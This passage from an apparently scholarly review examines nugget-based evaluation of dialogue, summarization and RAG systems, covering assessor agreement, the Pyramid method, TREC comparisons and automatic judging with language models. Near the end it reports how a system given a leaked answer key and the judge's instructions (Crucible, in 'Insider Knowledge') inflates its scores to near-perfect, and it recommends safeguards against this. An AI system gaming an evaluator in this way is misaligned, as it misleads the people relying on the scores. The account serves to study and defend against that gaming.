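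Some older reference-based measures did not track the human scores. Recall@1, which checks whether a system's top recommendation is the item in a reference conversation, had a Pearson correlation of −0.142 with them. This supports the objection to fixed references in conversation, since a user may be happy with many different films. But a single reference film is a much narrower standard than a list of nuggets, so the failure of Recall@1 isn't evidence against nugget keys like those for iKAT.

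FACE's advantage is more convincing for single turns and dialogues. Its average Pearson correlation was 0.551 for systems trained on the ReDial dataset and 0.580 for those trained on OpenDialKG, compared with 0.433 and 0.485 for G-Eval. With three dialogues per system, FACE's ranking for overall impression had a Spearman correlation of 0.8 with the human ranking. G-Eval needed about twice as many dialogues to do as well.

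### How much does the splitting contribute?

FACE differs from G-Eval mainly in that it splits the conversation into particles and optimizes its instructions. Joko and Hasibi also tested a version of FACE that splits the conversation but keeps the original instruction. The table gives average Pearson correlations for single turns and dialogues.

| Method | ReDial systems | OpenDialKG systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
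| Direct request | 0.360 | 0.435 |
| G-Eval | 0.433 | 0.485 |
| FACE without optimization | 0.432 | 0.443 |
| FACE | 0.551 | 0.580 |

Without optimization, FACE ties with G-Eval on one group of systems and trails it on the other. Joko and Hasibi consider this evidence that their particle-based approach is effective. But G-Eval doesn't split the text, so a tie with it shows that splitting does little harm, not that it makes the scores more accurate. Nearly all of FACE's lead over G-Eval comes from optimization, which adds 0.119 for the first group and 0.137 for the second.

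Unoptimized FACE beats the direct request by only 0.008 on the OpenDialKG systems and by 0.072 on the ReDial systems. Even the larger gain may not come from splitting, since FACE also samples several ratings and has the model evaluate in steps.

The averages don't show how much the results vary between aspects. On the ReDial systems, FACE without optimization had a correlation of 0.605 for whether the assistant understood the user, compared with G-Eval's 0.490, but 0.339 for efficiency, compared with 0.488. Efficiency here means suggesting a suitable item within the first three interactions, and an average over all the particles in a dialogue doesn't reflect when each one occurred. Splitting may therefore improve the evaluation of some qualities but make it worse for others.

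Optimization might work especially well with particles, in which case splitting would contribute to the final scores. To find out, someone would have to optimize instructions for rating whole turns and dialogues, use 16 of them as FACE does, and compare the results. Neither Joko and Hasibi's paper nor Joko's thesis reports this experiment.

### Chit-chat and fault-finding

The optimized instructions transfer to other language models. Joko and Hasibi kept the same pool of 96 instructions and chose the best ones for each new model. With Gemma 2B, a model about a quarter the size of Llama 8B, FACE's correlation with human ratings of overall impression was 0.688, still higher than G-Eval's 0.617 with the larger model.

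The results for casual conversation are weaker. Joko and Hasibi used two existing sets of rated chit-chat and tested only whether replies fit the context. The table gives the average correlations over both sets.

| Method | Pearson | Spearman |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FACE, 8B model | 0.486 | 0.525 |
| G-Eval with GPT-3.5 | 0.480 | 0.501 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | 0.601 | 0.638 |
| UniEval | 0.605 | 0.597 |
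| FACE, 72B model | 0.625 | 0.639 |

Joko and Hasibi say in their introduction that FACE with an 8B model outperforms methods that use GPT-4 on these conversations, but their figures contradict this. The small version also trails UniEval, an older method that turns evaluation into yes-or-no questions. The 72B version has the best averages, but its lead over G-Eval with GPT-4 on Spearman's correlation is only 0.001. This version used instructions chosen with the help of ratings from the other chit-chat set. Joko acknowledges in the thesis that FACE needs testing on more kinds of conversation and that it "may not replace expert human evaluations".

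Particles could still be useful if they helped developers find faults, even if splitting added nothing to accuracy. Joko and Hasibi illustrate this with two film recommenders, UniCRS and BARCOR. UniCRS scores higher on older measures based on recall, but people prefer BARCOR. FACE's scores suggest a possible reason, since UniCRS does better on relevance and efficiency while BARCOR does better on understanding the user, especially in the early turns. Particles in which the system asks about the user's preferences average 45.5 out of 100 for BARCOR and 39.0 for UniCRS.

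The conversations printed in Joko's thesis fit this explanation. One user asks UniCRS for the best fantasy film and gets three reasonable suggestions. The user then asks which has the most comprehensive plot, and UniCRS replies, "yes it does". The user asks it to choose one, gets the same reply, and asks whether it understands the question. BARCOR instead begins by asking what kind of films the user likes.

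A developer could learn the same thing by reading a few of these conversations. Particle scores would be more useful for finding such failures among thousands of conversations, but only if the faulty statements get the low scores. Joko and Hasibi call their comparison a preliminary, small-scale case study, and CRSArena-Eval has no human ratings of individual particles to check the scores against.

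## Do people agree on the units, their importance and their presence?

People have judged nuggets and SCUs one by one, which nobody has yet done for FACE's particles. They can disagree about what the units are, how important each one is and whether a text contains it. Of two assessors writing a key for the Mill Bridge question, one might list the cracks and the danger of collapse separately, while the other writes a single nugget, "the bridge is unsafe". They might agree on the list but disagree about the importance of the detour. Or they might agree on both and still disagree about whether "fractures in the girders" conveys the nugget about cracks in the load-bearing structure.

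Most studies vary only one of these judgments and hold the others fixed, so good agreement on one is little evidence of agreement on the others. In DCH-2, for example, every turn was a unit, so annotators could not disagree about the units, but alpha for the turns' labels was only 0.395.

### Where one unit ends and the next begins

Nenkova and Passonneau tested agreement on units by separately annotating the same four summaries about the crisis at Philippine Airlines. They sometimes cut a sentence in different places. In a clause about the ground crew union turning down a settlement, one included "after" at the start and the other included "which" at the end. They removed such differences because these don't affect the meaning. They then treated each word as an item and its SCU as the label, and counted some disagreements as less serious than others, depending on the relative sizes of the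 SCUs. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.81, just above the usual standard of 0.8.

This was about the easiest test the method could have had, because the two coders had invented it and annotated only about 400 words on one subject.

Even so, the choice of coder affected the score of one of the four summaries, which got 0.82 on the first coder's pyramid and 0.74 on the second's. The other three summaries' scores differed by at most 0.03 between the two pyramids. The next-lowest summary scored 0.83 and 0.84. Nenkova and Passonneau treat gaps below 0.06 as no difference, so the two lowest summaries are equally good on the first pyramid, but one is clearly worse on the second. An analysis of variance found no significant difference between the annotations, but with only four summaries it was very unlikely to find one.

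The units in the key also depend on who wrote the summaries, even when annotators agree on how to split them. Each new writer adds SCUs, so two teams that split text the same way would get different lists if they started with summaries by different writers.

### Does careful splitting pay off?

If people can't fully agree on the units, it matters how much the scores depend on them. Nawrath, Nowak and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation*, replaced human-written SCUs with cruder units to see how the scores changed. They used three collections of machine summaries that people had already scored by the Pyramid method. For each kind of unit, they estimated which units a summary conveyed using a language model trained to judge whether one text implies another.

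The crudest units were random phrases of three to five words from the human reference summaries. Another kind was the sentences of those summaries. The table shows how well the resulting scores correlated with the human Pyramid scores in two of the collections: PyrXSum, where a reference summary averages 21 words, and TAC09, where each topic has four reference summaries with 387 words in total.

| Units | PyrXSum, systems | PyrXSum, single summaries | TAC09, systems | TAC09, single summaries |
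| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human-written SCUs | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Units written by GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| Whole sentences | 0.97 | 0.37 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| Random phrases | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.96 | 0.65 |

Splitting hardly matters for comparing systems. Even random phrases reach 0.94, so anyone who only wants to know which system is better on average could skip the SCUs. Careful splitting does make a large difference for single short summaries. A PyrXSum reference has about two sentences but five SCUs, so a judge who can only accept or reject a whole sentence often can't credit just one of its facts. TAC09 has 27 sentences and 32 SCUs per topic, so the two kinds of unit are much more alike. The third collection, RealSumm, falls in between, with 0.59 for SCUs and 0.48 for sentences on single summaries.

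The comparison favors the SCUs, though, because the human scores used as the standard came from those same SCUs, and Nawrath and colleagues' matching model was trained on SCUs from an earlier test. The experiment therefore shows how well other units can replace these SCUs, but not that the SCUs are the right units.

Nawrath and colleagues rated GPT-4's units about as clear and accurate as the human ones, yet GPT-4's units did worse at scoring short summaries. The researchers suspect that the human units have some quality their ratings missed, but the SCUs' built-in advantage could also account for at least part of the gap.

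### How much a nugget matters

In the 2006 trial of nugget pyramids that Dang and Lin analyzed, NIST's assessors labeled the nuggets for 75 "Other" questions quickly, "without giving each decision much thought".

The assessors could disagree badly. For the six nuggets about Prince Edward's wedding, the nine sets of labels have an alpha of about 0.10, which is close to chance agreement. Dang and Lin printed this example to show how opinions vary, so agreement may be lower here than in most cases.

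The primary assessor, who labeled every list twice, changed only the label of the courtship. But the first pass had only two vital nuggets, the courtship and the wedding's location. The change would have raised the recall of an answer that gave only the location from 0.50 to 1.00, and lowered the recall of one that gave only the courtship from 0.50 to zero.

Such changes had little effect on the overall results. Dang and Lin compared the 59 runs' scores from the primary assessor's labels with their scores from the pooled labels. The Pearson correlation was 0.987 for scores averaged over the 75 questions and 0.870 for scores on single questions.

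Both figures use the same lists of nuggets and the same decisions about which answers conveyed them. They show that reweighting a fixed list rarely changes which run does well, but not what would have happened if other assessors had written the lists or read the answers. The primary assessor also supplied two of the nine sets of labels in the pool, which raises the correlations slightly.

Pooling made the scores more informative. In 16.4% of cases, an answer that scored zero by the primary assessor's labels scored above zero by the pooled ones. Of the 1,711 possible pairs of runs, a significance test found a difference in 617 with pooling and 557 without it. Even with pooling, 64% of the pairs showed no significant difference. Someone who thinks a score should reflect what one real user wants could also object that pooled scores separate more runs by a standard that no user holds.

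Lin and Demner-Fushman had run a harsher test on older data, in which each of their nine volunteers replaced the official assessor. Kendall's tau between the volunteers' rankings and the official one averaged 0.90 for TREC 2003, 0.92 for 2004 and 0.88 for 2005. The lowest tau was 0.84, for one volunteer in 2005, which means that about 200 of the 2,556 pairs of runs changed order (that year's test had 72 runs).

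A pyramid built from all ten sets of labels matched the individual rankings more closely, with averages between 0.93 and 0.94. Some of that improvement is automatic, since each person's labels made up one tenth of the pyramid.

### How many writers it takes to settle the weights

In the Pyramid method, writers disagree about importance by including different facts in their summaries. Nenkova and Passonneau recommend four or five summaries per pyramid, though in one place they call for at least five. They also counted each kind of error separately. The table shows their results, with the nine-summary pyramids as the standard.

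| Summaries in the pyramid | Equal pairs that looked different | Different pairs that looked equal | Better summary scored clearly lower | Average rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 41% | 23% | 8% | 0.41 |
| 2 | 27% | 23% | 3% | 0.65 |
| 3 | 16% | 19% | 1% | 0.77 |
| 4 | 9% | 17% | 0% | 0.87 |
| 5 | 5% | 14% | 0% | 1.00 |

With a single reference summary, the most common error is finding a difference that isn't there. Adding summaries by other writers quickly removes most of these false differences. It is much slower to reveal the real differences that a small pyramid misses, and a pyramid built from five writers' summaries still misses one in seven. Missing a real difference is usually less harmful than finding a false one, because it leads to no decision instead of a wrong one.

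The last column covers ranking five summaries at once. Nenkova and Passonneau needed a correlation of at least 0.85 for significance, which the pyramids of four summaries just reached. The correlation of 1.00 for pyramids of five comes from only three rankings, one for each set of articles.

They also measured how many reference summaries were needed before the choice of writers no longer affected which of two summaries scored higher. For pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1 on the largest pyramids, the average was 5.5. With fewer, the worse summary could still tie with or outscore the better one under some combination of writers. With a single reference, a summary's score could vary by as much as 0.5 depending on who wrote the reference.

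These results probably make small pyramids look better than they are. The summaries in each small pyramid were also part of the nine-summary standard, so a pyramid of five already contained more than half of the standard's summaries. A standard built from nine new writers' summaries would have been a stricter test.

### Whether a text conveys a unit

Assessors can be inconsistent even in matching units to a text, which ought to be the easiest judgment because they have both the text and a written list of units. *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Summaries* (Lin and Hovy, 2002) studied the judging at the first Document Understanding Conference in 2001. Nenkova and Passonneau cite its finding that judges of summaries agreed with their own earlier decisions in only 82% of cases.

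NIST's assessors there marked whether a machine summary expressed all, most, some, hardly any or none of each sentence in a human summary. In one case the human summary put an earthquake's death toll at 3,000 and perhaps 5,000, and the machine summary had "Thousands of people are feared dead". It's hard to say whether that is all of the information or most of it. Because most systems copied sentences from the documents, the same sentence often appeared in several summaries, and assessors didn't always give it the same mark.

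For summaries of single documents, 18% of the 5,921 judgments involved conflicting marks, which is where the 82% comes from. For summaries of several documents, the kind the Pyramid method was made for, only 7.6% of the 6,963 judgments did. This rate may be lower because fewer sentences were repeated, rather than because the judging was better. Systems working from ten documents are less likely to copy the same sentence than systems working from one, and a sentence that appears in only one summary can't get conflicting marks. For the same reason, 82% probably overstates how often assessors repeat a judgment when they have to make it twice.

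Ruthven, Azzopardi and colleagues (2007) ran a cleaner test by accident, which they describe in *Intra-Assessor Consistency in Question Answering*. The team took part in a TREC 2006 task on complex questions, such as what financial relationships exist between drug companies and universities. They were interested in how people judge answers, so they searched the documents by hand instead of building a system. They submitted the same 137 answers as both of their runs, not realizing that the assessors would have to judge each one twice.

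The assessors found 86 nuggets in one copy and 89 in the other, but not all the same ones. Ruthven and colleagues list 23 nuggets that an assessor marked in only one copy. They report that the assessors judged 13% of the nuggets differently, but that is a share of all 175 marks. There were only about 100 distinct nuggets, so assessors marked nearly a quarter of them in one copy and missed them in the other, even though each assessor read the same text both times.

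Ruthven and colleagues also calculated overlap, the number of nuggets found both times divided by the number found at least once. It averaged 0.85 across assessors, but was 0.95 for one assessor and 0.61 for another. Overlap varied even more by type of question. It was 0.97 for questions about evidence that goods were transported from one place to another, but 0.54 for those about someone's position on an issue. The nuggets that assessors missed tended to be more abstract. It is fairly clear whether an answer mentions a shipment, but a person's position may have to be inferred from several remarks. There were only six questions of each type, so the exact figures could easily change with other questions.

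Assessors were no more consistent about vital nuggets than about okay ones, so these slips also affect the nuggets that matter most. They were somewhat less consistent on topics where the answers contained few nuggets, which is also where a single slip distorts the score most.

*Deconstructing Nuggets* (Lin and Zhang, 2007) used identical answers from the same TREC task to simulate how assessors behave. Researchers can use such a simulation to estimate how much a run's score might change if the assessors judged it again, and compare that change with the gap between two systems' scores. Pradeep and colleagues cite this study among the older research that their automated method builds on.

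### Low agreement, similar scores

Nenkova and colleagues compared how different people do the matching. At DUC 2005, 26 untrained volunteers worked under time pressure to match machine summaries to pyramids that a team at Columbia University had built. Each pyramid had between 88 and 171 SCUs, and an annotator had to consider every one for each summary. On six topics, two annotators each matched all 27 summaries.

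The table shows how well each pair agreed on the SCUs, how well their modified Pyramid scores correlated across the 27 summaries, and how far apart their average scores were.

| Topic | Alpha for matched SCUs | Correlation of scores | Gap between average scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 633 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| 324 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| 426 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| 695 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.04 |
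| 400 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.04 |
| 407 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.04 |

The alphas are all well below 0.8, but most of the correlations are high. Annotators who match different SCUs can still reach the same score, since two SCUs of weight 2 count as much as one of weight 4.

Alpha also predicted poorly which pairs would produce similar scores. The pair with the highest alpha had the lowest correlation, and the pair with the lowest alpha had a correlation of 0.91. With only six pairs this may be chance, but it is a reason to report both how well the annotators agreed and how much the scores changed, as Nenkova and colleagues recommend.

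The annotators disagreed in different ways on topics 633 and 324. On 633, the two annotators gave almost the same average score but agreed least about which summaries were better. On 324, one annotator's scores were about 0.10 higher on average. One of the two had been short of time and skipped the consistency-checking script. A constant difference like this doesn't affect a ranking if the same person judges every system, but it would if each annotator judged half of them.

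DUC 2005 also allows a rough comparison with overall marks. Two NIST judges marked every summary from 1 to 5 for how well it met the request. Averaged over 20 topics, their marks for the 25 systems had a correlation of 0.83. Four of the six pairs of Pyramid annotators had a higher correlation on a single topic, without any averaging. Both members of a pair had the advantage of working from the same pyramid, so they didn't have to judge importance, though removing that decision is a large part of an answer key's purpose.

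### Why errors can cancel out

Suppose an assessor makes the wrong yes-or-no decision on one nugget in ten, at random. The typical error in recall on one topic is then

√(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ number of vital nuggets)

Averaging over topics divides this by the square root of the number of topics if errors on different topics are independent. The last two rows of the table correspond to the average answer keys of TREC's old tests and of AutoNuggetizer.

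| Vital nuggets per topic | Typical error, 1 topic | 10 topics | 50 topics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 14 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Random errors also pull scores toward 0.50. A system with a true recall of 0.60 will average 0.58, because it loses credit for a tenth of the nuggets it conveyed and gains credit for a tenth of those it didn't. A system at 0.50 will still average 0.50, so the gap between the two shrinks from 0.10 to 0.08, but their order stays the same.

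In TREC 2004, some teams submitted the same answers to the "Other" questions in two runs, and Voorhees lists how the scores of 13 such pairs differed. NIST had the same assessor judge all the answers to a question before starting the next, to keep the judging consistent. It left the remaining discrepancies uncorrected because they show how much error the evaluation contains.

In nine of the 13 pairs, at least one of the 64 questions received two different scores. The worst pair differed on 12 questions, yet its two averages were only 0.012 apart. Another pair differed on ten questions and had the same average to three decimal places. Someone who saw only the averages would have concluded that the assessors had judged that pair perfectly consistently. A developer using the scores to find questions the system had answered badly would have been misled on several.

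### When they don't

Averaging over topics doesn't help someone who cares about only one, and it helps only a little with ten. In the invented case above, with four vital nuggets and ten topics, the error in the difference between two systems is typically about 0.07, since both scores contain errors, so a gap of 0.05 could easily be noise. The estimate that ten topics are enough for good run-level correlations may hold for a varied group of systems, but it doesn't mean that ten topics are enough to tell two good systems apart.

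If a key has only one vital nugget, a single wrong decision changes recall from 1 to 0, and reaching the same accuracy takes about four times as many topics as with four vital nuggets.

Closely matched systems are hard to rank even with many topics. With 50 topics and four vital nuggets each, assessor error would reverse a true gap of 0.10 between two systems less than 1% of the time, but a gap of 0.02 about 30% of the time. These estimates include only matching errors, and the choice of questions adds further variation, which is partly why the TREC 2003 definition scores were so noisy.

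Lin and Hovy's data show the same pattern. They could produce 162 different rankings of the same 16 entries, depending on which of the assessors' conflicting marks they used. The entries included two people and two simple baselines. But entries only changed places within small groups. The two people always came first, and the three weakest entries always came last.

Adding more topics does not correct a bias that every judge shares. Suppose system A has a true recall of 0.50, mostly from dates and figures, and system B has 0.55, mostly from explanations of people's positions. If assessors overlook a fifth of B's points because they are abstract, B's measured recall is 0.44, and A wrongly appears better. With ten topics, A's lead might look like luck, but with a thousand it would look certain. The assessors might also agree with one another very well, since they all miss the same things. Ruthven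 and colleagues' results make this particular bias plausible, though the researchers measured only whether assessors were consistent and had no independent record of what the answers conveyed.

The nugget list can introduce a shared bias, because everyone in both tests of importance labels worked from one NIST assessor's list. The rankings would correlate just as highly even if that list had left out something most readers wanted. Voorhees's small pilot used separately written lists, so it didn't have this problem.

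A bias can also develop after the judging is finished, when developers keep improving their systems on the same test. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) looked for this in document search by collecting new judgments for a heavily used TREC test from 2019. The new assessors often disagreed with the old ones, but the overall ranking of systems held up, as it had in older studies. However, some models scored much lower with the new judgments, as one would expect if their developers had gradually fitted them to the original assessors' opinions. Developers who reuse a nugget key for years run the same risk, and they can check for this bias by having someone else write a new key.

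## Can automatic nugget scores stand in for human ones?

To replace human nugget scores, automatic ones have to lead people to the same conclusions about systems. They don't have to be perfect, because human scores are themselves noisy. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* that language models often agree with human judges, which leads some researchers to suggest that people may no longer be necessary. For nuggets, the main evidence comes from TREC's 2024 test of RAG systems.

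### The TREC 2024 comparison

Pradeep and colleagues compared two evaluations of the same 45 runs on 56 topics. In one, AutoNuggetizer used GPT-4o to write the nuggets and match them to the answers. In the other, NIST assessors edited AutoNuggetizer's draft list of nuggets for 36 topics and wrote the list from scratch for the other 20. The assessor who made a topic's list also matched it to all 45 answers, without seeing the model's verdicts. In total, the assessors made about 35,000 matching decisions.

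The table shows Kendall's tau between the fully automatic ranking of the runs and the human ones.

| How assessors made the nuggets | Topics | Vital strict | All strict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edited a draft | 36 | 0.887 | 0.901 |
| Edited a draft, smaller sample | 20 | 0.826 | 0.838 |
| Wrote from scratch | 20 | 0.727 | 0.758 |

Forty-five runs form 990 pairs. The two evaluations order about 56 of those pairs differently when tau is 0.887, and about 135 when it is 0.727.

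The middle row shows that some of the drop between the first row and the last comes from having fewer topics. The anchoring that Pradeep and colleagues suspect could explain the remaining 0.10, because an edited list that still resembles the model's draft makes the automatic key look better than it is. But the assessors edited drafts for one set of questions and wrote lists for another, so the remaining gap could also be chance.

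### One topic at a time

Agreement was much weaker on single topics. Average per-topic tau ranged from 0.360 to 0.539, depending on the score and on how the assessors had made the nuggets. The figure for vital strict with edited nuggets was 0.490, which means the two evaluations order roughly one pair of runs in four differently.

Automating only the matching helped a lot. The table compares two levels of automation with the fully human scores for edited nuggets.

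| What GPT-4o did | Average per-topic tau | Tau over all answers together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrote and matched the nuggets | 0.490 | 0.328 |
| Matched the nuggets | 0.662 | 0.599 |

The last column gives the agreement when all answers to all topics are ranked in one list. An engineer who wants to know which questions a system handles badly needs this kind of agreement, and 0.328 is too low for that. Pradeep and colleagues call the fully automatic method "inadequate for fine-grained debugging of individual answers" but consider it good enough for comparing systems over many topics.

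Per-topic agreement is weak partly because the scores are coarse. An edited key has about nine vital nuggets, so 45 answers share about ten possible scores, and a single decision about a nugget can move an answer past several others.

A more serious gap is that only one assessor worked on each topic, so nobody knows how well a second assessor, writing and matching a separate list, would have agreed with the first. GPT-4o's per-topic tau of about 0.5 is as good as anyone could achieve if two people would also have reached about 0.5, but poor if they would have reached 0.8. Older studies don't settle this because they mostly had people relabel the same list, or compared averages over many questions.

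In individual matching decisions with edited nuggets, GPT-4o and the assessor both chose "supported" for 23.8% of nugget–answer pairs and "not supported" for 47.6%. Given how often each used each label, Cohen's kappa must be between about 0.5 and 0.6, which is a little below or about equal to GPT-4o's agreement with crowd workers on iKAT. Of the pairs that at least one of them labelled "supported", both did so for 61%. When TREC assessors unknowingly judged the same answers twice in 2006, the equivalent figure averaged 85%, and the least consistent assessor's was 61%. This is a demanding comparison because people usually agree with themselves more than with others.

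Pradeep and colleagues conclude that the model is stricter than people. It labeled 27% of the pairs fully supported, compared with the assessors' 36%. But it also used "not supported" slightly less often, because it labeled 19% of the pairs partially supported, compared with the assessors' 7%. If partial support earned half credit, the average scores would be nearly the same, at 0.37 for the model and 0.39 for the assessors.

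### The same comparison in 2025

Upadhyay and colleagues repeated the exercise with longer questions, using several models to draft the nuggets and GPT-4.1 to match them. For 20 runs on 22 topics, assessors edited the nuggets and matched them by hand. Vital strict scores agreed most closely with these human results when only the matching was automatic, and least closely when both the nuggets and the matching were.

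We can also use the published averages to count how many of the 190 pairs of runs changed order. The table leaves out ties. The assessors' own average score was 0.25.

| What models did | Average score | Pairs reversed | Tau, all 20 runs | Tau, assessors' top ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matched edited nuggets | 0.34 | 14 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Also wrote the final nuggets | 0.39 | 19 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
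| Also chose the source passages | 0.32 | 15 | 0.84 | 0.70 |

By this count, full automation did almost as well as automatic matching alone. The method in the middle row did worst, even though people still chose the passages, but a difference of four or five pairs may well be due to chance. All three methods did worse on comparisons among the ten best runs, where the gaps are smaller and which matter most to someone choosing a system.

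GPT-4.1 also gave all 20 runs higher scores than the assessors did on the same nuggets, whereas GPT-4o had graded more strictly than people the year before. The models, questions and instructions all differed, so it's hard to say why the direction changed. Automatic and human scores therefore can't be ranked on the same leaderboard, and subtracting a constant that worked the year before won't make them comparable.

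RAGTIME's run-level tau for coverage was even lower, at 0.55, but coverage there also depends on whether the citations support the text, so matching doesn't account for all of the disagreement.

### Do models choose the facts an expert would?

Unlike those studies, which compared rankings of systems, *Can Large Language Models Accurately Generate Answer Keys for Health-related Questions?* (Bartles, Gupta and Demner-Fushman, 2025) compared the answer keys themselves. It used 40 health questions with reference answers from a 2024 TREC test. Experts split the answers into 498 nuggets, about 12 per question, and at least two people reviewed each nugget. For example, one nugget from an answer about mutations in the gene RUNX2 was that they can cause extra teeth, and another was that they can reduce height.

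Seventeen language models then wrote nuggets for the same questions. A program measured how similar each model nugget was to each expert nugget and paired them one to one, most similar first, until no remaining pair reached a similarity of 0.7. The F1 score combines the shares of model nuggets and of expert nuggets that were paired.

| What the model received | Best F1 | Best model |
| --- | --- | --- |
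| The question | 35% | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| The question and the reference answer | 76% | Llama 3.3 70B |
| The question and the documents the answer cites | 34% | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| The question and documents from a search | 24% | Qwen 2.5 72B |
| The question, the answer and documents from a search | 63% | Qwen 2.5 72B |

Bartles and colleagues conclude that models have a limited ability to distill atomic facts. The 76% figure is the strongest support for this, because a model given the reference answer only has to split up a text. The main fault seems to be omission. In a manual check on three questions, when the three best models were given the answer, 83% to 92% of their nuggets were correct, but these covered only 55% to 67% of the experts' nuggets.

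The 35% for the question alone is harder to interpret because each question had only one reference answer. If that answer recommended surgery without naming a procedure, a model that correctly named one got no credit. A low score therefore reflects both real errors and different choices of facts. The models also date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may well split texts better, but they still can't tell from the question alone which facts one particular expert chose to include.

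AutoNuggetizer produced a ranking of systems close to the human one, even though it works from a question and documents, a setting in which no model here scored above 34%. DoGMaTiQ's nuggets also ranked systems well without closely resembling the human ones. The low F1 scores are therefore weak evidence against using automatic keys to rank systems. They matter more to a developer who uses the key as a list of what a good medical answer must contain.

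### When one model writes the answer, the key and the verdict

In TREC's example about African rulers and the slave trade, GPT-4o wrote the answer, the nuggets and the judgments. If a model usually includes certain points when it writes about a subject, it will put them in its answer, list them as nuggets, and recognize their wording when it judges. Facts that the model tends to leave out will be missing from both the answer and the nuggets, so their absence won't lower the score. Researchers call this problem circularity, and Dietz argues that such a score can't distinguish an answer that addresses the user's need from one that "sounds like what an LLM would write".

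If every system relies on similar models, circularity raises all the scores together and leaves the ranking unchanged. The ranking changes when some systems have more in common with the judge than others do, as may have happened when Llama generated DoGMaTiQ's nuggets.

The 2025 RAG results show no sign that automatic matching with GPT-4.1 favored text written by GPT-4.1. Three of the 20 runs that assessors judged have GPT-4.1 in their names. Moving from human to automatic matching raised the scores of those three by 0.09 on average, the same as for all 20 runs. This is a small check, and other teams may have used GPT-4.1 without saying so in the run name.

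*Insider Knowledge* describes a larger effect in document search, which Clarke and Dietz found in an experiment with UMBRELA, the program that grades passages for AutoNuggetizer. Earlier studies had found a tau of 0.89 between UMBRELA's ranking of systems and the human one. When the systems reordered their results by UMBRELA's grades, tau fell to 0.63, and to 0.38 among the top ten. Human judges also found that the reordering had improved the results, but UMBRELA's grades no longer reliably showed which system was best.

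This weakens the most obvious defense of automatic scoring, that it has agreed with people so far. The agreement found for the systems compared may not extend to later systems whose builders have borrowed parts of the evaluation.

### Systems built to collect nuggets

Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) present one such system, Crucible, in *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. It writes question-and-answer nuggets from the documents it finds, then builds a report from cited sentences that answer them. Dietz and colleagues argue that working from explicit questions avoids repetition and keeps every statement traceable to its source. On requests from NeuCLIR, TREC's 2024 report-writing pilot, Crucible had much better nugget recall and citations than GINGER, an earlier nugget-based system.

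*Insider Knowledge* uses Crucible to measure how much a system can gain from knowing about its evaluation. Auto-ARGUE scored the reports against NeuCLIR's answer keys, which people had written without help from a language model. When Crucible had the real answer key in place of its own nuggets, its nugget recall rose by 44% to 59%. When it also had the judge's instructions, it scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on recall, citation support and two other measures. The researchers don't regard these scores as real achievements. They read a report from the basic system and one on the same request from the system with inside knowledge, and couldn't agree on which had more relevant facts.

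A system in normal use has to guess the key, and at TREC 2025 Crucible didn't guess it especially well. Dietz and colleagues report these coverage scores for its runs:

| Test | Crucible's runs | Median entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RAG (preliminary results) | 0.48 to 0.54 | 0.62 |
| RAGTIME, short reports | 0.27 to 0.35 | 0.33 |
| DRAGUN, background on news articles | 0.16 to 0.17 | 0.11 |

They call their best RAG result comparable to the median, though it is clearly lower. On DRAGUN, Crucible scored well above the median, but its reports didn't reliably score best on the topics where it guessed the assessors' questions best. The near-perfect scores therefore show how inflated scores could become if a key leaked or became easy to predict, not how much systems gain today.

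Other researchers openly design systems for nugget scores. *NuggetIndex* describes a mismatch between systems that retrieve whole passages and evaluators who score single facts. Its system stores each fact as a separate record with the dates for which it holds. It reports 42% higher nugget recall than systems that retrieve passages or plain statements, and a 55% lower rate of conflicting information. Users would notice the second improvement whatever the scoring method.

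*Decompose, Estimate, Select* (Tu, Kurumthottam and Suel, 2026) splits each question into ten smaller ones, estimates which documents answer each, and picks ten documents that together answer as many as possible. Tu and colleagues tested this method on the TREC 2024 questions with the human-written nuggets. They compared it with choosing documents by relevance alone and with choosing them by looking at the answer key.

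| How they chose the documents | Share of nuggets in the documents | Vital strict score of the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By relevance | 0.79 | 0.350 |
| By estimated coverage | 0.80 | 0.351 |
| By the answer key | 0.89 | 0.322 |

Even choosing documents using the key didn't produce fuller answers. The language model writing the answers left out most of the available nuggets. Asking the model to name the documents it had underused and then rewrite the answer did help. Two rounds of this, without the key, raised the vital strict score by 0.086, to 0.424. The share of sentences with proper support fell from 0.70 to 0.66, a difference that could be due to chance.

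Tu and colleagues also tried giving the model the text of the nuggets it had missed. The share of available nuggets that appeared in the answer rose from 0.33 to 0.77, but the share of supported sentences fell to 0.41 because the model repeated facts it couldn't trace to a document. A citation check would expose this kind of leak, but it didn't expose Crucible's because Crucible takes its sentences from documents and can first test them against the judge's own instructions.

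Tu and colleagues' self-correction looks like a real gain, since a system arguably should write down the facts a reader needs and then cover them. But a single language model, Llama 3.3 70B, judged all their answers, and they acknowledge that the scores may inherit its biases. Finding out whether readers would see the improvement would require asking them.

*Insider Knowledge* recommends safeguards that rely mostly on secrecy and variety. Evaluators can hide the answer keys, vary the judge's instructions, and keep one judging model hidden from developers. They can also run the scoring on a platform that doesn't reveal the test to developers, as TREC's Auto-Judge track does. In 2025, TREC drafted nuggets with several models, which provides some variety, though GPT-4.1 still merged the drafts and did the matching.

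### People write the key and a model matches it

Dietz proposes a different way to divide the work between people and models. People who correct a model's proposals tend to accept them, and people who give a long answer a single mark without help get tired and judge inconsistently. So in Dietz's prototype, a person decides what matters before any model makes a suggestion.

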